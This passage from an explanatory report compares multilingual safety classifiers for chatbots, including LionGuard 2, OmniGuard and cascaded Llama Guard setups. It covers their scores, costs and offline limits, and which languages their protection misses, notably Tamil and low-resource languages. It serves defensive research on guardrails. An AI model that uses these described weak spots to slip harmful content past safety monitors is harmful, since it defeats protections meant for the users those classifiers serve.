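Adding the English data helped Tamil more than average, raising its F1 from 50.9 to 66.5 on RabakBench, the Singaporean benchmark. Adding machine-translated Malay and Tamil comments to the Singlish ones, instead of the English data, lowered Tamil F1 to 23.1. Tan and colleagues reviewed the translations and suspect that GPT-4o mini softened the toxic comments or misunderstood their context. Translated training data did help PolyGuard and CultureGuard.

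The choice of embedding model mattered even more. The team trained the same classifier on several models' embeddings and measured F1 on RabakBench:

| Embedding model | Singlish | Chinese | Malay | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | 88.1 | 87.8 | 78.4 | 66.6 |
| Cohere multilingual v3.0 | 64.2 | 67.9 | 60.9 | 56.4 |
| Cohere v4.0 | 61.1 | 66.2 | 38.9 | 3.8 |
| BGE-M3 | 51.9 | 65.1 | 60.6 | 51.0 |
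| Snowflake Arctic v2.0 | 44.6 | 55.0 | 45.4 | 41.7 |

Another table in the paper swaps the Chinese and Malay scores, but other guards' results on RabakBench support the order shown here.

A developer can't choose an embedding model just by checking whether it gives a sentence and its translation similar numbers. Snowflake's model did this best for Chinese, Malay and Tamil but had some of the lowest F1 scores. Cohere's newer model was also much worse in Tamil than its older one, so an upgrade could remove protection from one group of speakers without the developer noticing.

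LionGuard 2's high scores on RabakBench need some caution, because the same team built the benchmark and flagging everything in it would give an F1 of about 87. Native speakers also wrote 391 deliberately difficult messages, of which LionGuard 2 classified 85.5% correctly in Chinese, 79.5% in Malay and 40.7% in Tamil. Flagging every message would have been correct for 84% of the Chinese and Malay messages and 67% of the Tamil ones. LionGuard 2 therefore doesn't solve the problem for Tamil speakers, as Tan and colleagues acknowledge.

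The small classifier cannot work without OpenAI's embedding model, so the operator has to send every message to OpenAI. This step causes most of the delay and shares users' text with another company. If OpenAI changes or withdraws the model, the operator has to retrain and retest the classifier. An open model such as BGE-M3 would avoid this dependence, but it scored 36 points lower on Singlish.

### Using the chatbot's own representations

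A chatbot already converts each prompt into lists of numbers as it prepares an answer. *OMNIGUARD* (Verma, Hines and colleagues, 2025) trains a small classifier on these numbers instead of running a separate guard model.

The team first found the layer where the chatbot represents meaning most similarly across languages. They scored each layer by measuring how similar its numbers for an English sentence were to its numbers for the translation, then subtracting the average similarity to translations of other sentences. In Llama 3.3 70B, the 57th of roughly 80 layers scored highest. A classifier on that layer averaged 73% accuracy on four tests, compared with 59% on the last layer.

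The team took 2,800 English examples and machine-translated them into 52 other languages and 20 ciphers, such as shifted alphabets. They trained the classifier on about half of these and tested it on all of them. Average accuracy on harmful-prompt tests was as follows:

| Guard | High-resource languages | Low-resource languages | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| OmniGuard | 88.3% | 85.6% | 2.7 |
| PolyGuard 7B | 94.5% | 79.2% | 15.3 |
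| Llama Guard 3 8B | 82.2% | 75.8% | 6.4 |

OmniGuard was also 81.9% accurate in languages and ciphers left out of its training. The team trained a version of PolyGuard further on the same languages as OmniGuard, and it was 75.1% accurate. The languages left out included Amharic, Zulu and Lao, but the paper reports only the average.

However, most of the tests can't measure false alarms. Nine of the 13 test sets appear to contain only harmful prompts, since a guard that flagged almost nothing scored between 0% and 0.2% on them. On the four sets that also include harmless messages, PolyGuard was 1 to 3 points more accurate than OmniGuard, so OmniGuard's advantage may come partly from flagging messages more readily.

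OmniGuard adds about a hundredth as much computing time as the fastest separate guard in the study, because it uses numbers the chatbot already computes when it processes the prompt. But it works only if the operator has access to those internal numbers, which rules out most commercial chatbots.

The classifier is also limited by the chatbot, because its only input is the chatbot's list of numbers. If the chatbot produces nearly the same numbers for a threat and a harmless remark in Amharic, no classifier trained on those numbers can tell the two apart. Verma and colleagues found that OmniGuard was generally more accurate in languages where Llama was better at telling positive from negative text.

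This limit is partly reassuring, because a chatbot that can't understand a harmful request is less likely to give a useful answer. The greater danger is a request that the chatbot understands well enough to answer but represents differently from the harmful examples used in training. The chatbot may fail to refuse such a request for the same reason the classifier fails to flag it.

### Sending uncertain cases to a larger classifier

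An operator can use a small classifier for most messages and pass the uncertain ones to a larger one. Suppose the small classifier costs 1 unit per message and the large one costs 20. Every message goes through the small one, so if a share e is passed on, the average cost is

cost = 1 + 20e

If the small classifier sends 10% of English messages to the large one, the average English message takes 3 units of compute. If it sends 40% in another language, the average there is 9 units, still less than half of what using the large classifier for everything would take. But speakers of that language wait for the second check four times as often. If the small classifier runs on a phone and the large one on a server, their private messages also leave the device four times as often.

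*SafeRoute* (2025) combines the 1-billion- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama Guard 3. It first considers an ideal case, in which the larger model takes over only when it is right and the smaller one is wrong. On an English test set, this ideal combination had a clearly higher F1 than either model alone and used the larger model for only a small portion of messages. In practice, operators don't know in advance which verdicts are wrong, so *SafeRoute* trains a separate model to predict this.

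Many systems rely on the small classifier's own uncertainty instead. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025), for example, describes a monitor of a model's internal activity that runs calculations that need more compute only when the first score is neither clearly high nor clearly low. Relying on uncertainty fails when the small classifier is confidently wrong, a problem that *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) calls "confident miscalibration".

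Suppose a small classifier sends any message with a suspicion score between 20% and 80% to a large one that never errs. In English, the small classifier alone would miss 10 of 100 harmful messages, but 8 of those score in that range, so the large one catches them and recall rises from 90% to 98%. In a language the small classifier handles poorly, it would miss 40. If 30 of those score below 20%, the large classifier receives and catches only the other 10, and recall rises from 60% to 70%. The gap between the languages narrows only from 30 points to 28.

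In some languages, poor calibration is likely to make the small classifier confident in wrong verdicts, so it doesn't pass those messages on to the large classifier. If it passes on few messages in a language, it could therefore be classifying that language well or badly. To find out which, an operator could send the large classifier a random 1% of all messages, which would add only 0.2 units to the average cost. Native speakers would still have to check some of the large classifier's verdicts.

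A safer rule is to send every message in a language the small classifier handles poorly to the large classifier. If such languages make up 5% of traffic and English the rest, the average cost is 3.85 units, compared with 3.30 when the small classifier passes on only the 40% of those messages it is uncertain about. This rule avoids the small classifier's confident errors, but the language detector has to be reliable and the large classifier has to be better in that language. In Bengali, the larger version of Llama Guard 3 misses far fewer harmful requests than the smaller one. But in African languages, gpt-oss-safeguard scored lower at 120 billion parameters than at 20 billion.

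### What works offline on a phone

A phone without a connection can't use most of these arrangements as their developers built them.

| Option | Offline on a phone |
|---|---|
| Translating first | Possible in principle. At 4 bits per parameter, a system of X-Guard's size would take about 1.9 gigabytes, but translation would be slow |
| Large embedding model | Not with LionGuard 2, which needs OpenAI's servers. A small open embedding model could work, with lower accuracy |
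| Chatbot's own representations | Only if the chatbot itself runs on the phone. OmniGuard's multilingual results come from a 70-billion-parameter model, far too large for one |
| Larger classifier for uncertain cases | Only the small classifier works. The app has to block uncertain messages, allow them or hold them until it reconnects |
| Limiting the service to tested languages | Yes, with a small language detector |

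Ahia and colleagues describe speakers who have little computing power and pay high prices for mobile data. These speakers would therefore benefit least from options that rely on a server.

### Limiting the service to tested languages

An operator can also offer a chatbot only in languages where its classifier has passed a test. This is the simplest way to keep people from relying on an untested classifier, and it makes it harder for attackers to use the language where the classifier is weakest.

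Restricting a service to the languages its classifier supports can also exclude many people. Llama Guard 3 officially supports eight languages: English, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish and Thai. An operator that served only these would turn away speakers of Arabic, Bengali and Swahili. Tan and colleagues list Tamil as unsupported by Amazon's guardrail, so a service in Singapore restricted to the languages that guardrail supports would exclude one of the country's four official languages.

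The restriction is also hard to enforce fairly. A detector that labels Maithili as Hindi would let Maithili speakers through without tested protection. A detector that rejects messages that mix languages would block ordinary Singlish. Detectors could also reject people who write a supported language in an unusual dialect or spelling.

People who are turned away lose the chatbot's help with health, school or work. Some can switch to English or French, though they may express themselves less precisely. Those who speak only the excluded language cannot switch, and some may turn to a chatbot with weaker safeguards. The operator also receives no messages in that language that it could use to build a better test, so the exclusion can last.

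A partial restriction would do less harm. In an untested language, the operator could turn off open-ended conversation but still offer answers that native speakers have checked, such as information about clinics or school enrollment. It could also publish a list of untested languages with a testing date for each. Reviewing a test set costs so little that a large company would find it hard to justify leaving a widely spoken language untested for long.
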